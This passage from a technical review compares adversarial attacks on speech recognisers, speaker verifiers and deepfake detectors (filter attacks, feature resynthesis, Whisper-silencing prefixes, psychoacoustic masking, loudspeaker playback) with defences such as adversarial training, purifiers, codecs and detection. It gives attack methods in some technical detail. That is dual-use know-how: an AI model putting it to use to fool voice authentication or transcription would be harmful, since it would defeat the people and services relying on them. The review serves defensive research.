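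Alavi adapted adversarial training to this attack. A filtered recording has the form

$$\tilde{x} = x + v * x, \qquad \|v\|_2^2 \le \varepsilon$$

where *v* is a list of 256 adjustable filter weights and the asterisk stands for convolution, which replaces each sample with a weighted sum of its neighbours. The perturbation *v* ∗ *x* follows the speech, so it is strong in loud passages and vanishes in silence. It can also be much larger than the additive perturbations in most other studies. For a signal with equal energy at all frequencies, a budget of 0.25 allows a perturbation only 6 dB below the signal.

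Running a full attack on every batch would be slow, so the training program keeps a bank of eight filters and improves them a little at a time. It trains half of them to make fake speech look genuine and the other half to make genuine speech look fake. Each update reuses the backward pass that trains the detector, as in the "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues. The program applies all eight filters to both kinds of speech, so the detector can't learn to recognise fakes by their filter. An extra loss term keeps the embedding of a filtered recording close to that of the original.

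An epoch took 6.9 minutes, compared with 6.7 with random filters and 4.4 with ordinary training. The table gives EER in percent, averaged over five training runs. The last row shows results for one-step adversarial training with additive noise at 30 dB.

| Training | ASVspoof, clean | ASVspoof, attacked | In-the-Wild, clean | In-the-Wild, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 14.0 | 11.0 | 37.2 |
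| Random filters | 1.6 | 8.7 | 13.2 | 36.7 |
| Worst-case filters | 1.5 | 5.1 | 13.1 | 27.8 |
| Additive adversarial | 1.4 | 6.4 | 11.5 | 44.9 |

On ASVspoof, the additive method seemed to defend against filters nearly as well as training on filters did, but on In-the-Wild it left the detector more vulnerable than ordinary training did. A developer who tested only on ASVspoof would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Alavi ran only one untuned version of the method, so a multi-step version might do better.

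Alavi fixed the hypotheses and tests in advance, which is unusual in this field. The first study failed because worst-case filters gave a higher average EER than random filters across attacked and unattacked tests (6.77% against 5.86%). A second study used smaller budgets, five additional training runs and the attack on In-the-Wild, which no model had faced before. Over ten runs, the EER under attack was 28.7% with worst-case filters and 36.7% with random ones, and worst-case filters did better in nine of the ten. But the attack hadn't fully converged. Tripling its length in two of the runs raised the EER with worst-case filters from 32.3% to 36.1%, though most of their lead over random filters remained.

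A much simpler change, to how the final model is chosen, helped about as much. Training programs save a copy of the model after each epoch, and developers choose one by its results on validation data. Alavi instead chose it by its results on synthesis methods absent from the training set, including a short filter attack, which favoured copies from the first epochs. On a further set of unfamiliar synthesis methods, the ordinarily trained detector's EER under attack fell from 47.4% to 18.3%, compared with 19.5% for the detector trained on worst-case filters and chosen by the same rule. Its EER on clean speech was 5.1%, half that of the filter-trained detector. These results come from three training runs on one collection of speech, and Alavi has yet to repeat them on the main test sets.

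## Tests with perturbations the model was not trained on

Alavi found that training a detector on additive noise can leave it more vulnerable to filters than ordinary training does. Speech recognisers face a similar problem because adversarial training flattens the loss inside a small box around each recording, but attackers can use perturbations outside that box.

### Louder perturbations of the same kind

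The mildest change from the training conditions is to make the perturbation louder. Nafez and colleagues trained with perturbations at an SNR of 22 dB, then tested two of their Polish recognisers at five levels from 17 to 37 dB. At 17 dB, the perturbation has 1.8 times the amplitude used in training. They report that TransferBreaker remained robust at all five levels, though only against perturbations computed on the public model.

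Larger increases can overwhelm the defence, as happened to the best system of Joshi and colleagues at five times its largest training budget.

An attacker can also stay within the limit but distribute the perturbation differently. An attack called SAGO concentrates it in the speech and leaves the pauses mostly alone. When Nafez and colleagues tested TransferBreaker in Polish and Portuguese, its average WER was 25.0% under SAGO and 24.0% under their usual attack. The defence therefore doesn't depend on perturbations that fill the whole recording.

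*Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (2020) reports a similar result for networks that classify environmental sounds. Adversarial training made them more robust to six kinds of attack when the perturbation's L2 norm was limited, but considerably reduced their accuracy on unperturbed sounds. But protection against attacks limited in one norm may not carry over to another, since Jati and colleagues' PGD-trained speaker identifier did badly under an L2 attack.

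### Resynthesised speech

In June 2026, Liao and colleagues tested adversarially trained recognisers with an attack that slightly alters learned features of the speech instead of adding noise to the waveform. A speech encoder computes these features, which describe the sounds in each short frame of the recording. After the attack alters them, a vocoder uses them to generate new audio, which should sound like the same person saying the same words.

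They computed this attack and several others on undefended Whisper-small models, then tested adversarially trained versions on the altered recordings. The table shows results for the version trained with cross-entropy loss, as percent WER for English and percent character error rate for Chinese. SlothSpeech is a denial-of-service attack that perturbs the waveform, and the silencing prefix is a short sound placed before the speech.

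| Attack | English, undefended | English, trained | Chinese, undefended | Chinese, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 5.72 | 6.29 | 5.51 |
| PGD | 61.06 | 8.69 | 69.01 | 15.08 |
| SlothSpeech | 39.50 | 9.38 | 53.11 | 14.33 |
| Silencing prefix | 99.52 | 6.11 | 94.47 | 5.93 |
| Altered features | 75.43 | 71.26 | 72.25 | 66.57 |

On English speech, adversarial training removed about 95% of the errors that PGD had added, but only 7% of those added by altering the features. Three other forms of adversarial training did little better against the feature-based attack, with word error rates between 67% and 71%.

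The size of the waveform change helps explain this. Two recordings can sound alike even if their samples don't match closely. If the original and the new recording have equal power and a correlation of ρ, the SNR of the difference between them is

$$\text{SNR} = -10\log_{10}\big(2(1-\rho)\big)$$

A correlation of 0.9 between the original and resynthesized waveforms gives a signal-to-noise ratio of only 7 dB. Reaching 22 dB, the level Nafez and colleagues used in training, requires a correlation of at least 0.997. Resynthesis can therefore move a recording far outside the box of perturbations used in training without making it sound much different.

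Resynthesis alone doesn't cause the errors. When Liao and colleagues removed the part of the objective that raises the recognition loss, the resynthesised speech had a WER of only 6.6%. They don't report the same control for the adversarially trained models. Those models may be somewhat less accurate on vocoder output, but this is unlikely to explain an increase of more than 65 points.

The altered recordings also caused many errors in recognisers other than Whisper-small. WER was 53.0% for an undefended Whisper-large, 42.1% for a wav2vec 2.0 model and 39.8% for HuBERT. The last two use CTC instead of Whisper's decoder, so the attack seems to exploit weaknesses that different types of recogniser share.

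### What listeners heard

Liao and colleagues had ten volunteers listen to two sets of 100 samples. Each sample in the first set paired a clean recording with its altered version, and the volunteers judged the two indistinguishable in 86% of the pairs. The second set contained only altered recordings, and the volunteers found no significant distortion in 92% of them. Their manual transcriptions of the altered speech had a WER of 5.47%, close to Whisper-small's on clean speech.

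The study was small and had no control pairs of identical recordings. In an earlier listening test by other researchers, people judged identical pairs to be identical only 85% of the time, so 86% is about as good as one could expect. The changes were also mild by automatic measures. On a quality scale that gave the clean speech 3.76, the feature-based recordings scored 3.59 and the PGD recordings 3.31. By this measure, the feature-based attack distorted the speech less than PGD did, so greater distortion doesn't explain why it was more effective.

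### Reading the low figure for PGD

The 8.69% WER under PGD measures resistance to transferred attacks and is weak evidence of how the trained model would perform against an attacker with access to its weights. Nafez and colleagues measured WERs of 54% to 62% in white-box tests after standard adversarial fine-tuning, although they used different models, data and budgets.

The PGD attack also seems to have been weak for its size. It could change each sample by up to 0.02, which for speech with an RMS level of 0.05 allows an SNR as low as 8 dB, but it raised the undefended model's WER to only 61%. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, a PGD attack with about a twentieth of that amplitude, at an SNR of 35 dB, raised Whisper-small's WER to 75%. A better-tuned attack of the same size might have been harder for the trained model to resist.

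The feature-based attack was also a transfer attack, which makes its result more convincing, because an attacker who used the trained model's own gradients should be able to do at least as much damage. The 71.26% is therefore best read as a minimum for this kind of attack, and the 8.69% as an optimistic figure for PGD.

Liao and colleagues name the four training methods and the speech datasets for their adversarially trained models, but not the attack used in training, its budget or its number of steps. A reader can't tell whether the PGD test stayed within the training budget, or whether stronger training would have helped against the altered features. The paper also doesn't include a model given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, so some of the resistance to transferred attacks may come simply from the change in weights.

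### A prefix that silences Whisper

That missing control matters most for the silencing prefix. Whisper stops transcribing when it outputs a special end marker. A silencing prefix makes it output this marker at once, so the transcript is empty and the WER is close to 100%. The prefix is universal, meaning the same sound works on most recordings, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the speaker will say.

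Adversarial training reduced the WER under this attack from 99.52% to 6.11%, which is 0.4 percentage points above the trained model's WER on clean speech. Taken at face value, this is almost complete protection against a perturbation very different from those used in training.

But these prefixes can fail on models other than the one they were computed on. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, computed one on the English-only version of Whisper-small. It silenced that model on 94.8% of recordings but never silenced the smaller Whisper-tiny, whose WER was no higher than without the attack. A prefix computed on Whisper-tiny also failed completely on Whisper-small. Fine-tuning changes a model much less than switching to another size, but it might still be enough to stop a prefix from working.

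A fair test would compute a new prefix on the adversarially trained model. Liao and colleagues didn't do this, so they showed only that an existing prefix stopped working, and a new one might still silence the model.

### Perturbations hidden under the speech

An attacker can also exploit human hearing to get around a limit on each sample. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) describes three effects. Some sounds are too quiet to hear even in silence, particularly at very low and very high frequencies. A loud sound can hide a quieter one at a nearby frequency (frequency masking). It can also hide a quieter sound that comes shortly after it or, to a lesser extent, just before it. MP3 compression uses the same effects to discard sound that people won't miss.

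From these effects, one can estimate a masking threshold θ for every short frame *t* and frequency *f* of a recording. An attack then keeps the power of its perturbation, *P*, below the threshold:

$$P_\delta(t,f) \le \theta_x(t,f) \quad \text{for all } t, f$$

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used psychoacoustic hiding against a recogniser that was only partly neural. In its listening test, people understood the original words and never the attacker's. Qin, Carlini and colleagues attacked a fully neural recogniser in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, and all 1,000 of their examples made it output the attacker's exact sentence.

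They also ran online listening tests with 80 people, comparing their examples with those from Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack, which limits the change to each sample.

| Listeners' judgement | Clean speech | Carlini and Wagner | Masked perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recording contains noise | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| It is identical to the clean recording | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The masked perturbations were hard to notice but not completely inaudible. Listeners who heard a clean recording and its masked version picked the clean one as more natural 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

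In the final stage of this attack, Qin and colleagues placed no limit on the change to individual samples. Suppose a loud vowel reaches an amplitude of 0.3 and hides a perturbation 20 dB below it. The perturbation can then reach 0.03, more than seven times the 0.004 that a training budget of 22 dB allows for speech with an RMS level of 0.05. In a pause, nothing hides the perturbation, so it has to be almost silent, although the training budget still allows 0.004.

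The same approach works on speaker models. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition* (2020) found that masked perturbations were harder to hear than ordinary ones even when they had more energy.

Masking doesn't make a recogniser easier to fool at a given SNR. Olivier and Raj left the masked attack out of their results because masking changes how a listener hears the perturbation, not how much perturbation the attack needs. A defence that forces attackers to use more energy should therefore help against masked attacks too. But masking lets an attacker hide more energy, so testing a defence only at 27 dB may leave out stronger perturbations that people still wouldn't notice.

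### Training against masked perturbations

No one appears to have published work on adversarially training a recogniser or speaker model with masked perturbations. One obstacle used to be that these perturbations were hard to generate. Qin and colleagues struggled to satisfy the masking limit directly, so they first found a small ordinary perturbation and then reshaped it over many further steps.

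In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) enforce the limit more simply. After each PGD step, they reduce any part of the perturbation that exceeds the masking threshold. A training program could do the same instead of clipping each sample to ±ε, and this would probably add little computation compared with a pass through a large recogniser.

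Schwarzer and colleagues' attacks were far too slow for training. They targeted four networks that remove background noise from speech, and ran for 5,000 to 20,000 steps, or about an hour per recording. It is unknown whether ten steps would produce useful training examples. The masking thresholds are also only estimates, and Schwarzer and colleagues lowered theirs by 12 dB because listeners in earlier studies had still detected masked perturbations. The only defence they tested, adding random noise to the attacked recording, was moderately effective.

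Eisenhofer and colleagues removed the parts of the recording that can conceal masked perturbations, rather than training on such perturbations. Their filter deletes every component below the masking threshold, along with frequencies outside the main range of the human voice. They trained a Kaldi recogniser on the filtered speech, so it learned to work without the inaudible parts.

They then let an attacker with full knowledge of the filter use perturbations of any size. The attacks still worked, but a listening test with 355 people confirmed that the perturbations had become clearly audible. Raising the threshold further stopped the attacks altogether but reduced accuracy on ordinary speech. This approach doesn't prevent adversarial examples, and it can't protect a system when nobody is listening, such as an automatic moderation service. It shows that training can incorporate the limits of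 hearing without running an attack on every batch.

### Loudspeakers, rooms and microphones

So far, the attacker has supplied a digital file. Someone attacking a voice assistant may have to play the recording aloud, and the device then receives

$$y = h * (x + \delta) + b$$

Here *h* is a filter that describes the combined effect of the loudspeaker, room and microphone, and *b* is background noise. The loudspeaker and microphone strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. Echoes add delayed copies of the perturbation that no longer line up with the sounds they were meant to alter, and background noise can mask what is left of the perturbation.

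An attacker can prepare for unfamiliar rooms by optimising the perturbation over many simulated ones. When Qin and colleagues tested this in simulated rooms that the attack had not used, their ordinary masked examples never produced the target sentence, while examples optimised for varied rooms produced it about 63% of the time. Adding masking to the room-optimised attack lowered its success rate to 50%, and listeners still heard noise in 83% of these recordings, compared with 6% of clean ones. The attack did not yet work through a real loudspeaker.

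Liao and colleagues used the feature-based attack to alter 100 English utterances from three speakers, then played them through a real loudspeaker indoors and recorded them on smartphones. WER was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for clean speech played the same way. The attack was about as effective after playback as in digital form. This may be because it changes speech-like features that survive playback, but Liao and colleagues didn't play a waveform attack through the same equipment for comparison.

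The paper doesn't specify which recogniser transcribed the recordings or whether it had adversarial training, so the test can't show whether adversarial training helps against playback. It shows only that this attack doesn't need a digital connection. The experiment used a fixed volume and a phone pointed at the loudspeaker, and the paper describes it as preliminary.

### Playback attacks on speaker verifiers

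Researchers have tested playback more thoroughly on speaker verifiers. *AdvSV* (2023) is a public dataset of recordings made to attack four verifiers. The recordings were played through three loudspeakers, costing about $50 to $300, and re-recorded on three phones. This was done in a soundproof studio with the phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker, conditions close to ideal for an attacker.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. In the transfer attacks, the perturbation came from the other three verifiers. The ranges cover all nine combinations of loudspeaker and phone.

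| Verifier | White-box, digital | White-box, played | Transfer, digital | Transfer, played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet3 | 98.9 | 17.2–31.9 | 86.0 | 67.9–84.1 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 100 | 99.7–100 | 62.3 | 45.8–54.3 |
| ResNet | 100 | 99.6–100 | 62.5 | 49.7–58.2 |
| x-vector | 100 | 98.7–100 | 79.5 | 55.5–71.9 |

Playback barely affected the white-box attacks on three of the verifiers. The exception was RawNet3, which needed more than the 20 attack steps used, according to *AdvSV*. The perturbations may have pushed its scores only just past the threshold, leaving no margin for the losses in playback. Transfer attacks, which are more realistic, still succeeded in roughly half of cases or more. Better loudspeakers and phones generally helped the attacker.

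These perturbations were probably loud. Each step could change a sample by 0.004, which is twice the total change that Jati and colleagues allowed. The results therefore don't show that a perturbation as quiet as those in most training studies would still work after playback.

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, extended the dataset to eight verifiers and added a stronger attack. They trained a neural network to imitate playback and accounted for its effects when computing the perturbation. This raised the success rate after playback by an average of 17.8 percentage points, to at least 33.5%.

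*AdvSV* describes none of its four verifiers as adversarially trained. Adversarial training might or might not make playback attacks harder. Fooling a trained verifier should take a larger perturbation, and playback weakens the perturbation, so the two effects might add up. But an attacker who is free to play louder sounds can exceed the perturbation limit used in training, and perturbations optimised for playback differ from the ones PGD produces in training.

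### Commercial services

None of these studies establishes whether any commercial speech service uses adversarial training. Liao and colleagues list commercial recognisers among the systems that future work should test. The best indirect evidence against commercial use comes from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, which judges that companies would find adversarial training too costly. That judgement rested on one small experiment, not on information from the companies.

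Wang, Lei and colleagues cite two successful attacks on commercial services. One achieved high success rates on speech platforms, and the other was effective against commercial services and voice assistants without querying them during its preparation. The outcome of an attack doesn't prove whether a service uses adversarial training. Adversarially trained models also fail under strong attacks, and an attack can fail against a model without such training because perturbations often transfer poorly between recognisers with different architectures. Only the providers could settle the question, by publishing how they train their models or by letting outside researchers test them with full access.

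## Direct comparisons with other defences

Several defences process the recording instead of changing the model. Żelasko and colleagues tried to defend recognisers with randomised smoothing, which adds noise, and with vocoder resynthesis. Diffusion purification adds some noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy speech into clean speech in small steps. A neural codec compresses the recording into a series of codes and decodes it, which discards fine detail and perhaps the perturbation. Detection rejects recordings that look adversarial.

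A fair comparison between adversarial training and defences that preprocess the audio requires an adaptive attack. An attack computed on the model alone doesn't account for the preprocessing, so it is easier for those defences to withstand.

An adaptive attacker needs gradients through the processing. Write *T* for the processing and *g* for the gradient of the loss at the model's input, *T*(*x*). The gradient with respect to the waveform is then

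$$\nabla_x L\big(T(x)\big) = J_T(x)^{\top} g$$

where the Jacobian *J*_T describes how each output value changes with each input value. Sometimes the attacker doesn't know *T* in detail, or *T* includes a step such as rounding, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. A common substitute is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It runs the real processing forwards but uses a simpler function to compute the gradient. The simplest version treats the output as a copy of the input, so the attacker just uses *g*.

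### Forty speakers and an adaptive attacker

In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks ...*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) compared adversarial training with several of these defences. They took a speaker-embedding network trained on about 6,000 speakers and adapted it to identify 40 LibriSpeech speakers, using about four minutes of speech from each.

The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,283 test recordings. The PGD attack started from zero perturbation and apparently took seven steps. "Approximate" means the attacker used BPDA to approximate the vocoder's gradients, and "exact" means the attacker had the true gradients.

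| Defence | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.001 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Carlini-Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| FGSM training, ε = 0.001 | 97.5 | 80.9 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| FGSM training, ε from 0 to 0.01 | 89.1 | 77.0 | 24.5 | 7.2 | 32.3 |
| PGD training, ε = 0.001 | 97.2 | 90.3 | 19.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| PGD training, ε from 0 to 0.01 | 75.5 | 72.7 | 39.4 | 8.9 | 30.3 |
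| Smoothing | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 18.9 | 96.9 |
| Vocoder, approximate | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 97.2 | 98.8 |
| Vocoder, exact | 97.0 | 36.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 37.5 |
| Smoothing and vocoder, approximate | 95.6 | 94.8 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.2 |
| Smoothing and vocoder, exact | 95.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 14.4 | 92.8 |

Joshi and colleagues report an average accuracy under attack of 93% for smoothing combined with a vocoder, compared with 52% without a defence. The 93% applies only to an attacker who approximates the vocoder's gradient. When the attacker uses exact gradients, the average over the twelve attacks in their results is 76%, the same as for smoothing alone, so the vocoder added almost nothing against this better-informed attacker.

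Averages are also a poor way to judge adversarial training here. Over the same twelve attacks, PGD training with budgets up to 0.01 averages 48%, below the undefended network's 54%. Five of the twelve are FGSM attacks, which raise the undefended network's average because it still gets about nine in ten recordings right under them. An attacker who could run PGD would have no reason to use FGSM against that network.

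### Testing the case against adversarial training

Joshi and colleagues argue that adversarial training generalises poorly to attacks it didn't use, needs careful tuning and takes much longer than ordinary training.

Their results support the first point. The network trained with PGD at a budget of 0.001 kept 90.3% accuracy at that budget, but only 19.8% at ten times that budget and 4.4% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. It also did worse than the undefended network under larger FGSM perturbations, with 77.8% accuracy against 92.3% at a budget of 0.01. Smoothing failed too, but at a much larger PGD budget of 0.1, where the perturbation can be louder than the speech.

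The training budget strongly affected accuracy. With PGD training, raising the budget from 0.001 to 0.01 cut clean accuracy from 97.2% to 70.9%, and training did not converge at larger budgets. Drawing the budget at random instead of fixing it at 0.01 raised the FGSM-trained network's clean accuracy from 71.9% to 89.1%. FGSM training with a fixed budget of 0.1 produced a network that correctly identified 96.1% of FGSM examples but only 46.4% of ordinary recordings.

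Some of this sensitivity may come from the limited training data. The adversarial fine-tuning used less than three hours of speech, while the vocoder was trained on thousands of speakers. Pal and colleagues, with 100 hours of speech, reached 97.3% clean accuracy after PGD training at a budget of 0.002. No experiment shows how well the Johns Hopkins network would have performed at larger budgets if it had been trained on more speech.

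The study reports no training times, so it doesn't test the third objection. The sevenfold increase that Nafez and colleagues measured for recognisers is better evidence on that point.

Smoothing was the strongest defence that worked without keeping anything secret from the attacker, but its lead is probably exaggerated. Joshi and colleagues don't mention averaging gradients over several random draws, the usual way to attack a randomised defence. They also used few attack steps in the main comparison. When the attack used 50 or 100 steps and approximate gradients, smoothing with a vocoder scored between 70% and 78% instead of about 95%.

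The Carlini-Wagner attack was also mild. Its confidence parameter was zero, so it stopped at the smallest perturbation that changed the answer, and a little random noise can undo such a perturbation. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* reports results for fixed attacks on another model. As the confidence parameter rose from zero to its highest setting, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 0% with a filter that averages neighbouring samples, but only from 89.1% to 78.5% with added noise.

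### The same defences in verification

The smoothing noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, which is four times the level of speech with an RMS of 0.05. A network can apparently still tell 40 known speakers apart under such noise, but speaker verification is harder.

Joshi and colleagues tested the vocoder and smoothing on verification with half as much noise. The attacker had exact gradients and knew the enrolment recordings. The table gives the equal error rate (EER) in percent.

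| Defence | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.0001 | PGD, ε = 0.001 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | Carlini-Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20 | 48.89 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Vocoder | 3.08 | 23.98 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 41.97 |
| Smoothing and vocoder | 21.29 | 22.28 | 27.89 | 49.48 | 21.23 |

Smoothing protected the verifier against small perturbations, but its EER was 21.29%, so it would wrongly accept or reject about one ordinary recording in five. This is a much larger loss than in identification, where smoothing lowered accuracy by one or two points. The verification test didn't include an adversarially trained model, so it can't show whether adversarial training would have been better.

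### Adding a transformation to adversarial training

A developer can also use both kinds of defence together. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* reports tests of 22 transformations of the waveform or its features, alone and in combination with the PGD training that Jati and colleagues had used. The paper came with a public test platform called SpeakerGuard.

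Most of the transformations failed on their own once attackers accounted for them. Feature compression, a new method, worked best when combined with adversarial training. In a white-box test where the attacker also knew the defence, the combination raised accuracy by 13.62 points over adversarial training alone. It also made the attack require about a hundred times as much computation and larger perturbations. Other transformations didn't necessarily improve on adversarial training.

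Feature compression works on the frames of frequency features. It treats each frame as a point in space and uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort *N* frames into a smaller number of groups. It then replaces each group *C*ⱼ with its average:

$$m_j = \frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{a \in C_j} a$$

Only these averages go on to the speaker model, so changes that push frames in the same group in different directions cancel out. Without compression, an attacker can push each frame in whichever direction does the most harm. The algorithm also starts from randomly chosen frames, so the groups differ between runs. An attacker has to average gradients over many runs to find a perturbation that works on most of them, which probably explains much of the extra computation. A hundredfold increase would deter someone who wants to alter thousands of recordings, but perhaps not someone with a single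 valuable target.

The first-order approximation suggests why other combinations can fail. With a transformation *T* in place, a perturbation within the budget can raise the loss by about

$$\varepsilon\,\big\|J_T(x)^{\top} g\big\|_1$$

where *g* is now the gradient at *T*(*x*). Adversarial training makes the gradient small around the recordings used in training. If the transformation changes a recording substantially, *T*(*x*) may lie outside that region, where the loss can be steep again. The transformation may also remove information that the model needs. Training the model on transformed recordings should reduce both problems, but then the combination no longer has the convenience of an add-on.

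Results against fixed attacks would have led to a different choice of defence. On an older statistical model that identified ten speakers, accuracy under PGD-100 was 81.2% with added noise but only 20.8% with the best version of feature compression.

### Purifiers in front of Whisper

For recognisers, the most direct comparison comes from Nafez and colleagues. They put either a diffusion purifier or CleanUNet, a general-purpose network for removing background noise, in front of an ordinarily fine-tuned Whisper-Medium. They compared these systems with standard adversarial fine-tuning and with TransferBreaker, their method of training on perturbations that transfer from the public model. The table gives word error rate (WER) in percent.

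| Defence | Polish, clean | Polish, attacked | Portuguese, clean | Portuguese, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 86.7 | 12.5 | 83.6 |
| CleanUNet | 10.9 | 64.2 | 14.2 | 62.5 |
| Diffusion purifier | 23.1 | 51.8 | 29.4 | 54.4 |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 12.9 | 44.0 | 16.1 | 42.9 |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0 | 24.2 | 15.1 | 21.7 |

All the perturbations were generated using the public Whisper model, so the attack was not adapted to any of the defences. Standard adversarial fine-tuning gave a lower WER under attack than either form of processing. CleanUNet did the least harm to ordinary speech but left most of the attack's effect in place, which might be expected because it was designed to remove a different kind of noise.

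The diffusion purifier performed worse mainly because it damaged the speech. In Portuguese, the attack raised WER by 25.0 points with the purifier, from 29.4% to 54.4%, and by 26.8 points with standard adversarial fine-tuning. The purifier therefore limited the attack about as well, but its error rate was already much higher before the attack. The Polish results follow the same pattern, with increases of 28.7 and 31.1 points.

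A recogniser trained on purified speech might do better. Joshi and colleagues saw a similar effect with a variational autoencoder, which compresses the frequency features and reconstructs them. The autoencoder lowered clean accuracy in speaker identification from 100% to about 91%, and fine-tuning the speaker network with it in place restored accuracy to about 99%. Nafez and colleagues used the purifier with its recommended settings and don't report fine-tuning the recogniser on purified speech, so their comparison may understate what diffusion can do. However, the purifier would have to improve a great deal to match TransferBreaker.

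### The speaker encoder of a speech synthesiser

Diffusion purification looks better in the study by Li and colleagues, who attacked the speaker encoder of a text-to-speech system. The next table compares it with their strongest adversarially trained encoder under PGD. "Target" is the speaker the attacker wants to imitate, and "source" is the person who made the recording.

| Defence | EER on ordinary speech | Closest to target | Closest to source | Similarity to target | Similarity to source |
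|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.957% | 100% | 0% | 0.959 | 0.074 |
| PGD training | 4.626% | 4.02% | 95.98% | 0.392 | 0.781 |
| Diffusion purifier | 0.957% | 2.34% | 83.98% | 0.157 | 0.479 |

The purifier was better at keeping recordings away from the target speaker, but adversarial training better preserved the source speaker's voice. After purification, nearly 14% of the recordings were closest to a third speaker, and the synthetic speech had an average similarity to the source of 0.154, less than half the figure with adversarial training. Similarity to the target would matter most to a bank that wants to keep impostors out, while a synthesiser has to reproduce the right voice.

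The purifier's EER needs explaining because diffusion also damages ordinary speech. Li and colleagues therefore used a detector to send only suspicious recordings through the purifier, and they left the encoder unchanged. The detector caught every adversarial example of the types it had trained on, but they left unfamiliar attacks for later work. Any perturbation it missed would reach an undefended encoder. The attacks also targeted only the encoder, whereas an adaptive attacker would try to fool the detector too.

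### When a stronger attack does less damage

A weak adaptive attack can easily make a defence look good, as tests of neural codecs show. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested three codecs as preprocessing for small versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The study didn't include adversarial training, but its results are relevant to any comparison that does.

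These codecs store speech with a series of codebooks, each a list of standard vectors. The codec replaces a vector of speech features with the nearest entry in the first codebook, then encodes the remaining difference with the second codebook, and so on. Speech encoded with only a few codebooks is rough, and adding more preserves more detail, which can include the perturbation.

Under a fixed PGD attack with a budget of 0.001, Whisper's WER was 38.5% without a codec and between 8.9% and 11.1% with one. An intermediate number of codebooks often worked best. When Prescott and colleagues then ran a BPDA attack with five times the budget, the WER with the same codec settings was only about 7%.

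That result is suspicious because an attacker who knows about the codec can always use the fixed perturbation, so a competent adaptive attack should do at least as much damage. Prescott and colleagues found that the loss had barely risen during the BPDA attack. The attack computed poor gradients because it treated the codec's output as identical to its input.

They replaced this approximation with a better one. Instead of choosing the single nearest entry, their attack blends all the entries *e*ⱼ in a codebook, giving most weight to those near the feature vector *r*:

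$$w_j = \frac{\exp\big(-\|r-e_j\|_2^2/\tau\big)}{\sum_{l}\exp\big(-\|r-e_l\|_2^2/\tau\big)}$$

Lowering τ during the attack makes the blend more like the codec's real choice while keeping a usable gradient. This attack caused far more errors at low and intermediate numbers of codebooks, and largely removed the apparent advantage of intermediate settings. It may not be the worst case, since it used one schedule for τ throughout.

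The SpeakerGuard researchers had found that BPDA could not break some ordinary audio compression formats. The codec results suggest that BPDA's approximation may have been too poor to find perturbations that would have worked.

A July 2026 study by Bai and colleagues found that results in speaker verification also depend on the attack. The table gives EERs in percent under a 50-step attack with momentum, capped at 30 on the 16-bit scale. "Learned noise" is their own method, which uses a small network to shape the noise to suit each recording.

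| Purifier | Ordinary speech | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 69.35 | – |
| Random noise | 2.95 | 3.80 | 41.60 |
| Diffusion | 2.90 | 3.85 | 10.40 |
| Learned noise, two steps | 2.40 | 4.10 | 9.35 |

Random noise and diffusion perform almost the same under the fixed attack. Bai and colleagues also removed the denoising half of the diffusion purifier and found that the EER barely changed, so they concluded that the added noise provides most of the protection. But the adaptive attack raised the EER to 41.60% with noise and only 10.40% with diffusion, even though the two purifiers distort the recording by nearly the same amount. Either the denoising removes perturbations that survive the noise, or it makes the gradients less useful to the attacker. It is hard to tell which without an attack designed for the diffusion process.

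### Detecting attacks

Detection avoids the damage that purifiers do to ordinary speech. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents a detector that relies on the consistency of speech over time. It transcribes the beginning of a recording by itself and compares the result with the same part of the full transcript. The two should nearly match for ordinary speech, but they may differ for an adversarial recording, because the perturbation often depends on the whole recording. Joshi and colleagues point out that the method depends on the length of the excerpt and on a good recogniser, which may not be available for a speaker system's recordings.

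Bai and colleagues turned their purifier into a detector by comparing the verification score before and after purification. A large change suggests an attack. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary trials, the method caught 96.6% of the PGD examples. Replacing the purifier with plain random noise, a much simpler system, caught 94.55%. The attacks were fixed, and an adaptive attack could try to keep the two scores close.

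Even a 1% false alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If one recording in 10,000 is adversarial, the system raises about 100 false alarms for every attack it catches. This may be acceptable for a verifier, which can ask the customer to try again. Detection is less useful to a transcription service, because someone who perturbs a recording to keep it from being transcribed succeeds even when the detector catches it.

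### Why the rankings disagree

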